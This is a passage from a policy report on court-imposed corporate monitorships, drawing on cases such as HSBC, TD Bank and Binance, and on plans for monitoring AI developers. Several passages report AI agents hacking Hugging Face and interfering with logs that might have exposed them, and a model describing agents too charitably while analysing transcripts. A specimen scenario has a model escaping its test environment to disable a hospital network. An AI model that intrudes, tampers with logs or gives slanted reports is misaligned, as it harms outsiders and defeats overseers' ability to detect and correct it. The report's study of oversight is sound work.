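In April the families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave corporate defendants a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Their complaint has some force, since the challenge to Boeing's agreement had failed because Boeing did not keep the promises it made there. The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No further ruling was publicly known as of early December 2026.

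### Could a monitor have caught the missing bolts?

A monitor appointed in 2021 on the usual terms probably would not have found the fault with the door plug. The DPA was about fraud, so the monitor would have examined how Boeing dealt with the FAA and its customers, much as Kelley examined Toyota's statements and reports. Checking the factory's paperwork would not have revealed the fault either. The workers had not recorded removing the door plug, so nobody knew that the bolts needed inspecting.

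Boeing's repeated failure to follow its own procedure for removing parts was easier to find than the fault it led to. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, concluded that Boeing had not adequately trained, guided or supervised its workers in removing parts. A monitor with manufacturing experts and access to the factory floor could have compared some unfinished planes with their records, or asked mechanics how often they skipped the required form. Boeing might then have fixed the process before the plane left the factory in October 2023.

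The FAA's record is a reason for doubt. It had inspectors at Boeing and legal powers that no monitor has, yet the safety board found that the FAA too had failed to make Boeing correct these repeated violations. After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 of the planes a month, a step a monitor could only have recommended, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

A monitor would probably have helped prosecutors most. They had relied on Boeing's own reports until they announced the breach, four months after the DPA's term was due to end. With regular independent reports on Boeing's compliance programme, they might have learned of the failure in the first or second year, when they could still have used the agreement to make Boeing fix it.

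## The record in finance

Monitors should do better at banks than almost anywhere else, because banks keep a record of every payment and regulators already inspect banks. Four of the five cases below concern money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income) or sanctions, which forbid dealings with certain countries, companies and people. Banks and similar firms have to check who their customers are, watch their transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. In the fifth case, Wells Fargo opened accounts that its customers had not asked for, and a regulator limited the bank's growth for seven years.

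### HSBC's 2012 settlement

From at least 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank gave Mexico its lowest rating for money-laundering risk, despite plenty of evidence that drug cartels were using banks there. It therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, where traffickers were depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash each day. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Other parts of the group had helped customers in Iran, Sudan and elsewhere evade sanctions by removing their names from payment messages, one of which carried the note "do not mention our name in NY".

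In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year DPA and paid $1.9 billion, including civil penalties. It had already replaced almost all its senior managers and taken back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers. It also accepted a monitor and agreed to defer part of its top executives' bonuses while the DPA lasted.

Many people thought HSBC should have been convicted. A later congressional report, described in Money Laundering Bulletin's *Did George Osborne help HSBC avoid prosecution in the US?*, found that senior Justice Department officials had decided not to seek a conviction after British warnings of a "global financial disaster".

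### What HSBC's monitor found

Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, started work as the monitor in 2013. The DPA kept his reports confidential. The public knows something about them only because the judge, John Gleeson, approved the agreement on condition that he could supervise it, and ordered prosecutors to write to him every quarter.

Their letter of April 2015 summarised Cherkasky's first annual follow-up report. He believed HSBC was acting in good faith and making meaningful progress, but that some of it had been "too slow". HSBC still had a lot of work to do to put its written policies into practice. Senior managers in one line of business had also failed to cooperate properly with the bank's own compliance reviews. An outsider is well placed to notice this kind of resistance, which a company reporting on itself might leave out.

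Gleeson then ordered prosecutors to give him the full report. Later that year Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had complained about HSBC to a consumer regulator, wrote to Gleeson without a lawyer, suggesting that the report might be relevant to his complaint. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to publish the report and agreed to release a redacted version. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed.

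They won in July 2017, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017) that a court has no authority to supervise how a DPA is carried out unless there is evidence of impropriety. Gleeson therefore did not need the report for his work, so the public had no right to see it as a court document. One of the three judges, Rosemary Pooler, agreed with the result but urged Congress to consider giving courts a larger role.

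Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed, a news company, tried another way by requesting the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which put the report at about a thousand pages in *Leopold v. DOJ*, eventually let the Justice Department withhold it. An appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief in favour of secrecy in July, according to its *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026).

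The government mainly argued that criminals could use the report as a guide to HSBC's weaknesses. This was a good argument in 2015, but it is much less convincing nearly twelve years later, unless HSBC still has the same weaknesses.

### What changed at HSBC

HSBC's American bank had 92 full-time anti-money-laundering staff in January 2010 and about 880 by May 2012. The increase came while the bank was under investigation, before the monitor arrived. The deferred prosecution agreement and the monitor may have kept HSBC from reversing it once the pressure eased.

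The agreement ended on schedule in December 2017, and HSBC avoided a criminal record and the possible loss of some of its most profitable business with institutions, according to BloombergQuint's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017). Cherkasky's team stayed on for a time to report to British and American regulators.

The most reliable evidence of continuing problems came from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined HSBC £63.9 million in 2021. The regulator found serious weaknesses in the bank's automated system for spotting suspicious payments between March 2010 and March 2018, a period that includes the whole monitorship.

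Journalists found cases that suggested what such weaknesses could lead to. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, based on an investigation with BuzzFeed News and other outlets that drew partly on leaked Treasury documents, reports that HSBC continued to serve alleged criminals, people running Ponzi schemes and go-betweens for drug traffickers while Cherkasky was there. Many of the leaked documents were reports of suspicious activity that banks had filed themselves, so bank staff were noticing suspicious customers, but HSBC did not always stop moving those customers' money.

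The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Money-laundering ring pushed $4billion through HSBC* (2021) quotes HSBC's reply about another case. The bank said that it reported suspicions to local authorities "as appropriate", but that the monitor "serves a different role in helping a bank to improve its capabilities". HSBC was right about the monitor's role, because Cherkasky's job was to assess controls. He could correctly find that they were improving while criminals were still getting past them. A monitor at an AI developer could likewise report better testing procedures shortly before a model caused serious harm.

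HSBC also signed a DPA over currency trading in 2018, and its Swiss private bank signed one in 2019 for helping American clients evade tax. The offences in both cases had taken place by 2011, so neither is evidence that the monitor failed.

### Standard Chartered's extensions

Standard Chartered, another British bank, signed a two-year DPA in December 2012 for moving money on behalf of customers in Iran and other sanctioned countries. It paid $667 million in penalties that year, about half of it to New York State's financial regulator, which also installed its own monitor.

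In 2014 this monitor found that the bank's software had missed a large number of high-risk payments, many of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The regulator fined the bank $300 million, kept the monitor for two more years and suspended dollar payments for some high-risk clients in Hong Kong. This is one of the few known cases in which a monitor's work led so directly to action. The monitor had tested the software instead of only reading the policies, and reported to a regulator that could restrict the bank's business without proving another crime.

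The Justice Department extended its two-year DPA with the bank by three years that December and added a monitor, then granted several shorter extensions. In April 2019 the bank agreed to pay a further $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, considerably more than in 2012. The DPA continued for another two years without a monitor, bringing its total length to more than eight years.

The new American case concerned payments mostly made between 2007 and 2011, before the first settlement, so the larger penalty doesn't by itself show that the bank reoffended. But the British part covered poor controls that lasted until 2014, so some of the misconduct did continue after that settlement.

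Extensions kept the bank under pressure while investigators examined the older payments, and prosecutors eventually judged that it no longer needed a monitor. The bank's improvement may also have come from dropping many risky customers, which would probably reduce the criminal money it handled even if its controls were no better. Repeated extensions can also weaken the threat behind a DPA, because the company learns that prosecutors would rather extend the agreement than seek a conviction.

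### TD Bank's guilty plea

Prosecutors were tougher on TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92 per cent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. Senior managers insisted that budgets stay flat while the bank grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and bank employees helped two of them.

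TD's penalties came to about $3.1 billion. TD also received five years of probation, a three-year monitorship for the Justice Department and a four-year one for the Treasury. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, limited the total assets of TD's two American banks to $434 billion. If TD missed its deadlines for reform, the regulator could make the banks cut those assets by up to 7 per cent a year.

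The reforms were still unfinished in December 2026. TD had spent $561 million on them that year and expected to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Its chief executive, Raymond Chun, expected managers to complete their planned work in 2027, and the bank was starting to check whether the changes worked and would last. The head of its American business said the bank had improved its data and technology and made progress in checking customers' identities. These are the bank's own claims, and the monitors' reports are confidential.

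Courts are still hearing cases against individual TD Bank employees. Two received prison sentences in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). In October, a former branch employee in Florida admitted laundering about $4.8 million for small bribes (Appel, 2026, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*). Such cases often concern conduct from years earlier, so they are poor evidence of how well the bank's controls work now.

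As of early December 2026, neither the asset cap nor either monitorship was publicly known to have ended. The Justice Department's monitorship should last until about 2028.

TD's conviction has not ruined it. According to *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026), its American profits were growing rapidly by August 2026, and it plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve. TD's recovery makes the British warnings of 2012 about prosecuting HSBC look less persuasive, although HSBC was bigger and settled when the financial system was weaker.

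### Binance

Of these companies, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the most like an AI developer, because it grew extremely fast, sold a new technology worldwide and had long treated regulation as an obstacle. For years it let many customers open an account with only an email address, and it knowingly let Americans trade with people in Iran.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to sanctions, anti-money-laundering and licensing offences and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and later spent four months in prison. Binance accepted a Justice Department monitor for three years and a Treasury monitor for five. Weiss identifies the monitors as Frances McLeod, of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance, and Sharon Cohen Levin, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Both monitors started in 2024.

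Binance reported about 170 million registered users at the end of 2023 and 300 million two years later. If a monitor spends a year examining controls at a company growing this fast, the findings may be out of date by the time the review is finished.

#### The Iranian transfers

In early 2026 several news organisations reported that Binance had fired internal investigators who had warned executives that more than $1 billion had flowed to wallets linked to Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that at least four senior compliance employees had also left or been pushed out within three months, and quoted Robert Appleton, a former federal prosecutor, who called it "rather shocking" that this could happen during a monitorship. Binance denies firing the investigators over their findings and has sued the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* for defamation over its reporting.

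Whatever the reason for the firings, they show how much a monitor depends on a company's own investigators, who know its systems and can explain its records. A settlement could require the company to tell the monitor before dismissing any of them, so that the monitor can interview them first.

Binance found some of the problem itself. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Binance's internal review traced about $126 million to Iran-linked wallets, and that Binance removed a Chinese company called Blessed Trust from the exchange in January 2026. Prosecutors allege that Blessed Trust and another company used Binance to move money from sanctioned Iranian oil through a network of wallets that handled more than $1.5 billion.

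The company also says that its exposure to sanctioned parties fell by 96.8 per cent in 18 months, a figure given in Yellow's *U.S. Regulators Demand Binance Obey 2023 Plea After $1B Iran Transfers*. That would be a big improvement, but outsiders cannot check the figure against the monitors' reports. The drop could also have other causes, such as sanctioned users learning to hide behind more intermediaries.

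#### Where the monitorships stand

Binance's talks in 2025 about dropping the Justice Department's monitor do not seem to have succeeded. In September 2026, Daodu described the company as still under that monitor, with an end date of May 2027. The Treasury's monitorship should last until about 2029. In May 2026, the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews about possible sanctions violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). A week later, two members of Congress, Casten and Meeks (2026), wrote to both departments and both monitors asking for information.

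The Justice Department is reviewing whether Binance has kept to the 2023 settlement. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) reports that Tysen Duva, the head of the department's Criminal Division, confirmed the review to Bloomberg in October but did not accuse the company of a breach. Prosecutors are also investigating possible new sanctions offences. They have not charged Binance or its employees, and Binance denies wrongdoing.

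On 1 December, the *New York Times* reported that Binance had known about some suspicious transfers by an executive in Latin America before it fired him. The transfers involved accounts linked to suspected drug traffickers, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026). Binance's investigation did not establish the executive's motives, and the newspaper found no criminal charges against him. Binance eventually referred its findings to the Justice Department.

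It is too early to call the monitorships a failure. The monitors may have raised these problems privately, and their questions may have prompted some of Binance's discoveries. Politics also makes the case hard to interpret, since President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025 and the government was relaxing its oversight of cryptocurrency.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set its branch staff such demanding sales targets that they opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. In 2016 it paid $185 million in penalties, a small sum for a bank that made more than $20 billion a year. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it had improved how its board and managers controlled risk. Outside reviewers had to check the improvements.

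This was a regulatory order. Prosecutors reached their own settlement two years later, a $3 billion DPA with no monitor.

Wells Fargo initially hoped to satisfy the Federal Reserve within about a year, but it took more than seven, and the Fed lifted its cap on the bank's assets in June 2025. By the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase had grown from $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo was still at about $1.9 trillion.

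While under the cap, Wells Fargo hired a chief executive from outside in 2019, added thousands of people to its risk and control teams, and persuaded regulators to close a series of other orders. But it was also under pressure from Congress, prosecutors and several regulators, and the new chief executive might have made many of the same changes without the cap.

Wells Fargo was still harming customers in the meantime. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion, including $2 billion in compensation, for wrongly repossessing cars, mishandling mortgages and charging unlawful fees. Some of these practices had continued into 2022, four years after the cap began.

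### Limits on growth compared with fines

A company pays a fine once and can treat it as a cost of doing business. A cap costs the company more every month until it satisfies the regulator, which gives managers a reason to finish the reforms. Investors also notice a cap, because they can see competitors growing. A cap also makes a monitor's report more valuable to the company, since a good report may help end the cap sooner.

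Wells Fargo's experience supports this, though it is only one bank and nobody can observe how it would have behaved without the cap. The cap almost certainly got more of its managers' attention than the 2016 penalties did, but the evidence that the cap made customers safer is much weaker. TD may provide a second test, but its cap is combined with a conviction and two monitors, so their effects will be hard to separate.

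Caps can also harm people outside the bank. A bank that cannot grow may turn away depositors and borrowers, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve had to relax Wells Fargo's cap so the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An asset cap also does not limit profits, as TD's results show, because a bank can sell its least profitable assets and earn more in fees.

For an AI developer, the equivalent could be a limit on the computing power it uses for training, or a ban on releasing more capable models until it has fixed its testing. Either restriction would probably hurt much more than the fines courts can impose, since developers depend on investors who expect rapid growth. The restriction would need to match the danger, because a developer banned only from releasing models could keep training them and might still run a more dangerous test inside the company.

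### What finance has that AI lacks

Large banks have permanent supervisors, whose examiners can demand records at any time and remain after a monitor leaves, as they did at HSBC. The United States has no comparable supervisor for AI developers, so improvements made under a monitor could disappear once the settlement ended.

Finance also has detailed rules. For example, a bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, and a monitor can check whether it met that deadline. AI developers still write most of their own rules for testing models, so a monitor would often have to decide what good practice is before judging whether the company followed it.

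The third advantage is that banks have transaction records. A monitor can select 200 payments, work out which ones the bank's software should have flagged, and compare those with the ones it did flag. Developers keep logs of what their models do, but there is no agreed list of warning signs, and OpenAI's agents interfered with some of the logs that might have exposed them.

Despite all this, banks can fail to comply for years. Regulators fined American Express $350 million after finding that its banking unit had failed for about a decade to properly detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Bank of America agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the Treasury over similar failures. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* concludes that banks need investigators with real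 authority and proper oversight of their monitoring software.

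## What studies of many companies show

In cases such as Purdue and Wells Fargo, nobody could say how much a settlement had contributed to changes at the company, because lawsuits, regulators and new managers were also pushing for them. Comparing many companies can partly solve this problem, but few researchers have tried it. The most direct study found roughly a fifth fewer penalised violations at companies with monitors while the monitor was there, and no clear difference afterwards.

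GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), published when DPAs were becoming common, found that the Justice Department had begun to track how often it used DPAs and NPAs but had no measures for judging whether they helped to reduce corporate crime.

### Official figures on repeat offenders

In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2021). Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) gives a newer figure of 15 per cent for the department's agreements with large corporations.

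These are shares of settlements, so they don't measure the share of companies that reoffend. Suppose prosecutors reach 100 settlements in a year, and 15 are with companies that have settled before. If 150 companies had settled in earlier years, one in ten of them settled again that year, but if 1,500 had, only one in a hundred did.

*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) covers 212 DPAs, NPAs and guilty pleas by US listed companies from 2001 to 2018. Twenty-two companies, or about 12 per cent, had more than one, which gives a rough estimate of how often companies reoffend. The true rate is probably higher, because companies that settled near the end of the period had little time to offend again and get caught.

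But a second settlement does not always mean that a company offended again after the first. HSBC's settlements in 2018 and 2019 concerned conduct that ended before its 2012 agreement. The count also depends on how researchers treat subsidiaries. Toyota signed a DPA in 2014, and its truck-making subsidiary Hino pleaded guilty in 2025. Researchers who count the whole group would record Toyota as a repeat offender, but those who count each company separately would record none.

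Judges use yet another definition of a repeat offender. Bloomberg Government's *Close the Sentencing Guideline Gap for Corporate Convictions* points out that the sentencing guidelines recommend higher fines for companies with earlier convictions but ignore DPAs and NPAs. A company with several DPAs could therefore look like a first offender to a judge.

Of the 38 corporate repeat offenders that Public Citizen had identified by 2019, 36 were major corporations (Common Dreams' *Turns Out 'Tough on Crime' Is Only for the Poor*, 2019). By contrast, about 70 per cent of the 4,946 companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees (Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*). Critics conclude that lenient deals encourage big companies to reoffend. They may be right, but a bank with 200,000 employees also has far more chances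 to break the law than a builder with 20, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these counts alone.

### Whether corporate crime is rising

Nobody routinely measures how much corporate crime there is, although the US government surveys households about burglary and assault. *Building Better Compliance* quotes an exhaustive review by criminologists, who called corporate crime "a poorly understood problem with little known about effective strategies" to prevent it.

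In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin used banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and whistleblowers' complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission as substitutes for a crime rate. All three rose steeply, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Natasha Sarin on Corporate Crime and Punishment*. Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offending by listed companies was increasing. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value.

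The increase in complaints is weak evidence of more crime. The consumer bureau and the SEC's whistleblower programme both opened in 2011, so people were still discovering them. Banks also have a reason to over-report, because regulators punish them for missing a suspicious payment but seldom for reporting an innocent one. Lund and Sarin also did not compare companies that had settled in different ways, so even if crime did rise, their study cannot show that DPAs caused it.

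The finding about fines in *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020) is firmer, and it fits the JAMA study of drug companies, in which penalties were usually small relative to revenue. The paper recommends pursuing guilty individuals as well as fining companies, and urges the government to study corporate crime as it studies any other crime.

### Settlements compared with convictions

Shirley tested whether companies behave better after a DPA or after a conviction. The sample had 127 DPAs and NPAs and 85 guilty pleas. For each company, Shirley compared the chance of misconduct in a given year before and after its first settlement, then checked whether the change differed between the two groups.

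| Misconduct in a given year | Change after a DPA or NPA | Change after a guilty plea | P-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that federal prosecutors later pursued | Down 14 percentage points | Up 2 | 0.04 |
| Accounting misconduct that the SEC later acted on | Down 8 | No change | 0.118 |
| Violation that a regulator later penalised | Up 7 | No change | 0.117 |
| Accounts that the company later had to correct because of fraud or similar problems | Up 3 | Up 6 | 0.31 |

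The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no difference between the groups. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the gap in federal crimes meets that standard.

The apparent advantage of DPAs is hard to interpret because the two groups had committed different crimes. Prosecutors settled 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases with DPAs or NPAs, and 30 of the 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas. When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the chance of another federal crime fell by 18 percentage points after a DPA and 21 after a plea, so the advantage of DPAs disappeared. That comparison is fairer but less precise, because it includes only 18 guilty pleas.

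Some of the fall is probably automatic too, because the years before the settlement appear to include the original crime. A company that had paid bribes for six years would show a big improvement merely by stopping, while one that had spilled oil once would show a small improvement.

These results give little support to either side of the argument over DPAs. Critics could cite the increase in regulatory violations, but the gap between the two groups could easily be chance, and among financial crimes the increase was larger after guilty pleas.

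Shirley also found no significant extra effect on repeat prosecutions when a DPA required a monitor. Only 36 DPAs did, so a real effect would be very hard to detect. If about 12 per cent of those companies, or about four, would otherwise have been prosecuted again, monitors who halved the risk would reduce that to two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Companies with and without monitors

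Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied 193 DPAs and NPAs that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. They used the Violation Tracker database to count every violation for which federal agencies had penalised each company, which is a more common event than a repeat prosecution. Like Shirley, they compared how the numbers changed in the groups with and without monitors, so a group that had always had more violations would not distort the result.

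Violations at monitored companies fell by 18 to 25 per cent relative to the others while the monitor was on site. Before that, the trends in the two groups had not differed significantly. After the monitor left, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

An 18 to 25 per cent reduction in violations is useful but modest. The average company had 46 violations in twenty years, or a little over two a year, so the reduction amounts to one or two violations over a typical agreement of about two and a half years. Gallo and colleagues give a figure of 8 to 12 because they apply the percentage to the full twenty years.

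About 62 per cent of the violations the researchers counted were of employment or environmental law, and only 7 per cent were fraud or foreign bribery, even though 27 of the 59 monitors were appointed because of foreign bribery. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out violations of the same type as the original offence, so a large part of the improvement was in matters outside the monitor's main task. Perhaps a monitor makes a whole company more careful, but something else may also have improved these companies at the same time.

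#### Whether the effect fades

Gallo and colleagues' figures leave it unclear whether monitoring has a lasting benefit. Their main estimate is that monitored companies still had about 9 per cent fewer violations after monitoring ended, but the margin of error runs from roughly 26 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more. They nevertheless conclude that companies return to their earlier behaviour.

The delay between misconduct and punishment also makes these results harder to interpret. Shirley notes that Violation Tracker does not give the year of the misconduct, and estimates that punishment typically comes two to four years after serious misconduct ends. If Gallo and colleagues' counts follow the date of the penalty, some of the fall during a monitorship would reflect misconduct from before the monitor arrived, and some of the later rise would reflect misconduct that took place while the monitor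 was there.

There is separate evidence that the improvements fade. A software-based measure of how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls improved during the monitorship and then fell back. Executives can say the right things without meaning them, so this is a rough guide to how a company behaves. The changes lasted longer when the monitor had served as one before or stayed longer, which is a point in favour of repeat appointments, despite the conflict of interest they create.

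Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor directly costs a company about 2 per cent of its net income. They also found a lasting reduction in innovation, measured mainly through patents. Investors and auditors may still welcome monitors. Files, Martin and Sun (2022), cited by Shirley, found lower audit fees and more credible financial reporting at monitored companies.

### How selection can hide a monitor's effect

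Gallo and colleagues found that prosecutors were about 20 percentage points less likely to impose a monitor on a company that had voluntarily reported its offence, and more likely to impose one if the company had a large penalty or a less independent board. Monitors therefore tend to go to worse companies, so comparing companies with and without monitors can make effective monitors look ineffective.

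Suppose 20 companies sign DPAs. Ten have serious problems and would each commit 10 violations over the next three years without a monitor. The other ten are better run and would commit 7 each. Prosecutors assign monitors only to the first ten, and each monitor prevents 3 violations, so all 20 companies commit 7. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that monitors do nothing, although they prevented 30 violations. If each monitor had prevented only 2, the monitored companies would have committed more violations than the others.

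Comparing changes solves this problem if the worse companies had been committing 10 violations all along, but not if that number was about to change anyway. Companies often settle after an unusually bad few years, and many would improve without a monitor, so a useless monitor could also look effective.

Other reforms also make it hard to isolate the effect of monitors. In Gallo and colleagues' sample, 78 per cent of the monitored companies had to change their boards, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. When the researchers controlled for this requirement, the estimated effect fell to the bottom of their range and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was stronger, at about 25 per cent, in a sample of closely matched companies. They also matched companies on the wording of their agreements and got similar results. This makes selection a less likely explanation,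 but matching cannot account for things that only prosecutors knew.

### Crimes that nobody detects

All these studies count only the misconduct that somebody caught. A monitor can change that count without changing how often a company breaks the law. If a company commits 20 offences and regulators detect one in ten, it gets two penalties. Suppose a monitor halves the offences to 10 but also persuades staff to speak up, so that regulators detect three in ten. The company now gets three penalties and looks worse. Similarly, Standard Chartered was fined $300 million in 2014 because its monitor found failures.

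The error can also be in the opposite direction if regulators inspect a company less because it already has a monitor. Gallo and colleagues tested this for environmental inspections and found no reduction. That is reassuring, but environmental violations are only a quarter of the violations they studied.

### What prosecutors can conclude

On this evidence, monitors more likely than not reduce penalised violations while they are present. The evidence is too weak to establish whether the benefit lasts, or whether a DPA reforms a company better than a conviction does. It also provides almost no information about safety, because none of these researchers measured whether a company's products hurt fewer people. They also did not test Arlen and Kahan's theory that imposed reforms are worthwhile only where managers gain from weak controls.

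More cases will not settle these questions soon, because few new settlements include a monitor.

Better information about past cases would help more. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that research on monitors is limited and that the effects of monitors often fade. Martinez wants clearer standards and meaningful measures of whether behaviour has changed. Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) describes an earlier article in which Martinez proposes publicly reporting the outcomes of monitorships.

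Researchers could learn a great deal without the full confidential reports if the Justice Department published, in the same format for every case, when the monitor started and left, which controls failed their first test, and how many passed the final test. The department could also have someone repeat the tests two years after the monitor left, which would show directly whether the improvements had lasted.

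## What a monitorship of an AI developer would require

As of early December 2026, no court or prosecutor was publicly known to have appointed a monitor for a developer of advanced AI models. The closest comparison is the access that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave outside researchers that year. The researchers learned a great deal, but the companies could limit what the researchers examined and published. An order imposing a monitor would have to remove most of those limits.

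### What outsiders have seen so far

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR then studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The figures below for OpenAI come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and those for Anthropic come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

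| | OpenAI: the intrusion | Anthropic: the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Equivalent of about two and a half full-time people |
| Time at the company | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About fifteen employees |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, or whether its planned fixes would work, which are the main things a monitor would need to know.

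The investigators also depended on OpenAI to supply the evidence. The original plan was a two-day visit, and they started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received nearly 1,200 from a broader search and revised their report significantly. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI cooperated throughout, and a less willing company could have left them knowing much less about the incident.

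Many transcripts were too long for a person to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied.

METR also acknowledges in a footnote that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A monitor would have less reason to worry about this, because the company could not revoke the monitor's access.

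At Anthropic, METR's evaluators had access closer to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. But Anthropic could still redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but without it readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

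The access still made a difference to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. A monitor could question a developer's judgement in the same way, and a court could make the developer respond.

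### The specimen case and its scope

Suppose a developer with 4,000 employees is testing whether an unreleased model can hack. The model escapes the test environment and disables part of a hospital's network for two days. The security chief had turned off monitoring of the test to save time, but tells federal investigators it was on. The company pleads guilty to making a false statement, and the judge puts it on probation for three years with a monitor.

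Because the conviction is for the false statement, the monitor might not have to judge whether the developer's systems are safe, just as the monitor in the Toyota settlement did not have to judge whether the cars were safe. Federal law also requires discretionary conditions of probation to be reasonably related to the offence and the aims of sentencing, so the developer might object that its testing methods have nothing to do with a false statement. Prosecutors could avoid much of this argument by including the unsafe test in the facts the company admits and making the monitor's wider scope part of the plea bargain.

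The specimen order covers four subjects:

- how the developer approves, isolates and watches dangerous tests
- how it decides that a model is safe enough to release or to use internally
- how it keeps the records of those tests and decisions
- how it reports incidents to the authorities and to anyone harmed

The monitorship would not cover copyright, the chatbot's political statements or the developer's other activities. A monitor who finds evidence of another crime would report it to prosecutors but not investigate it.

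The order is a condition of probation rather than part of a DPA so that the judge can enforce it. In 2025 the Justice Department ended several monitorships early, in Glencore's case without explaining why. A judge can also end felony probation early, but only after at least a year and only if the company's conduct and the interests of justice justify it. A developer would probably fight a conviction harder than a DPA, so prosecutors would need strong evidence to get these terms.

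### The monitor's team

METR's study of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year and dealt with one broad question. The specimen order provides for ten full-time people: an experienced investigator in charge, four researchers who know how to train and test models, three security engineers, a lawyer, and a specialist in how organisations fail, perhaps from nuclear power or aviation. If each worked 1,800 hours a year at an average of $500 an hour, the team would cost $9 million a year.

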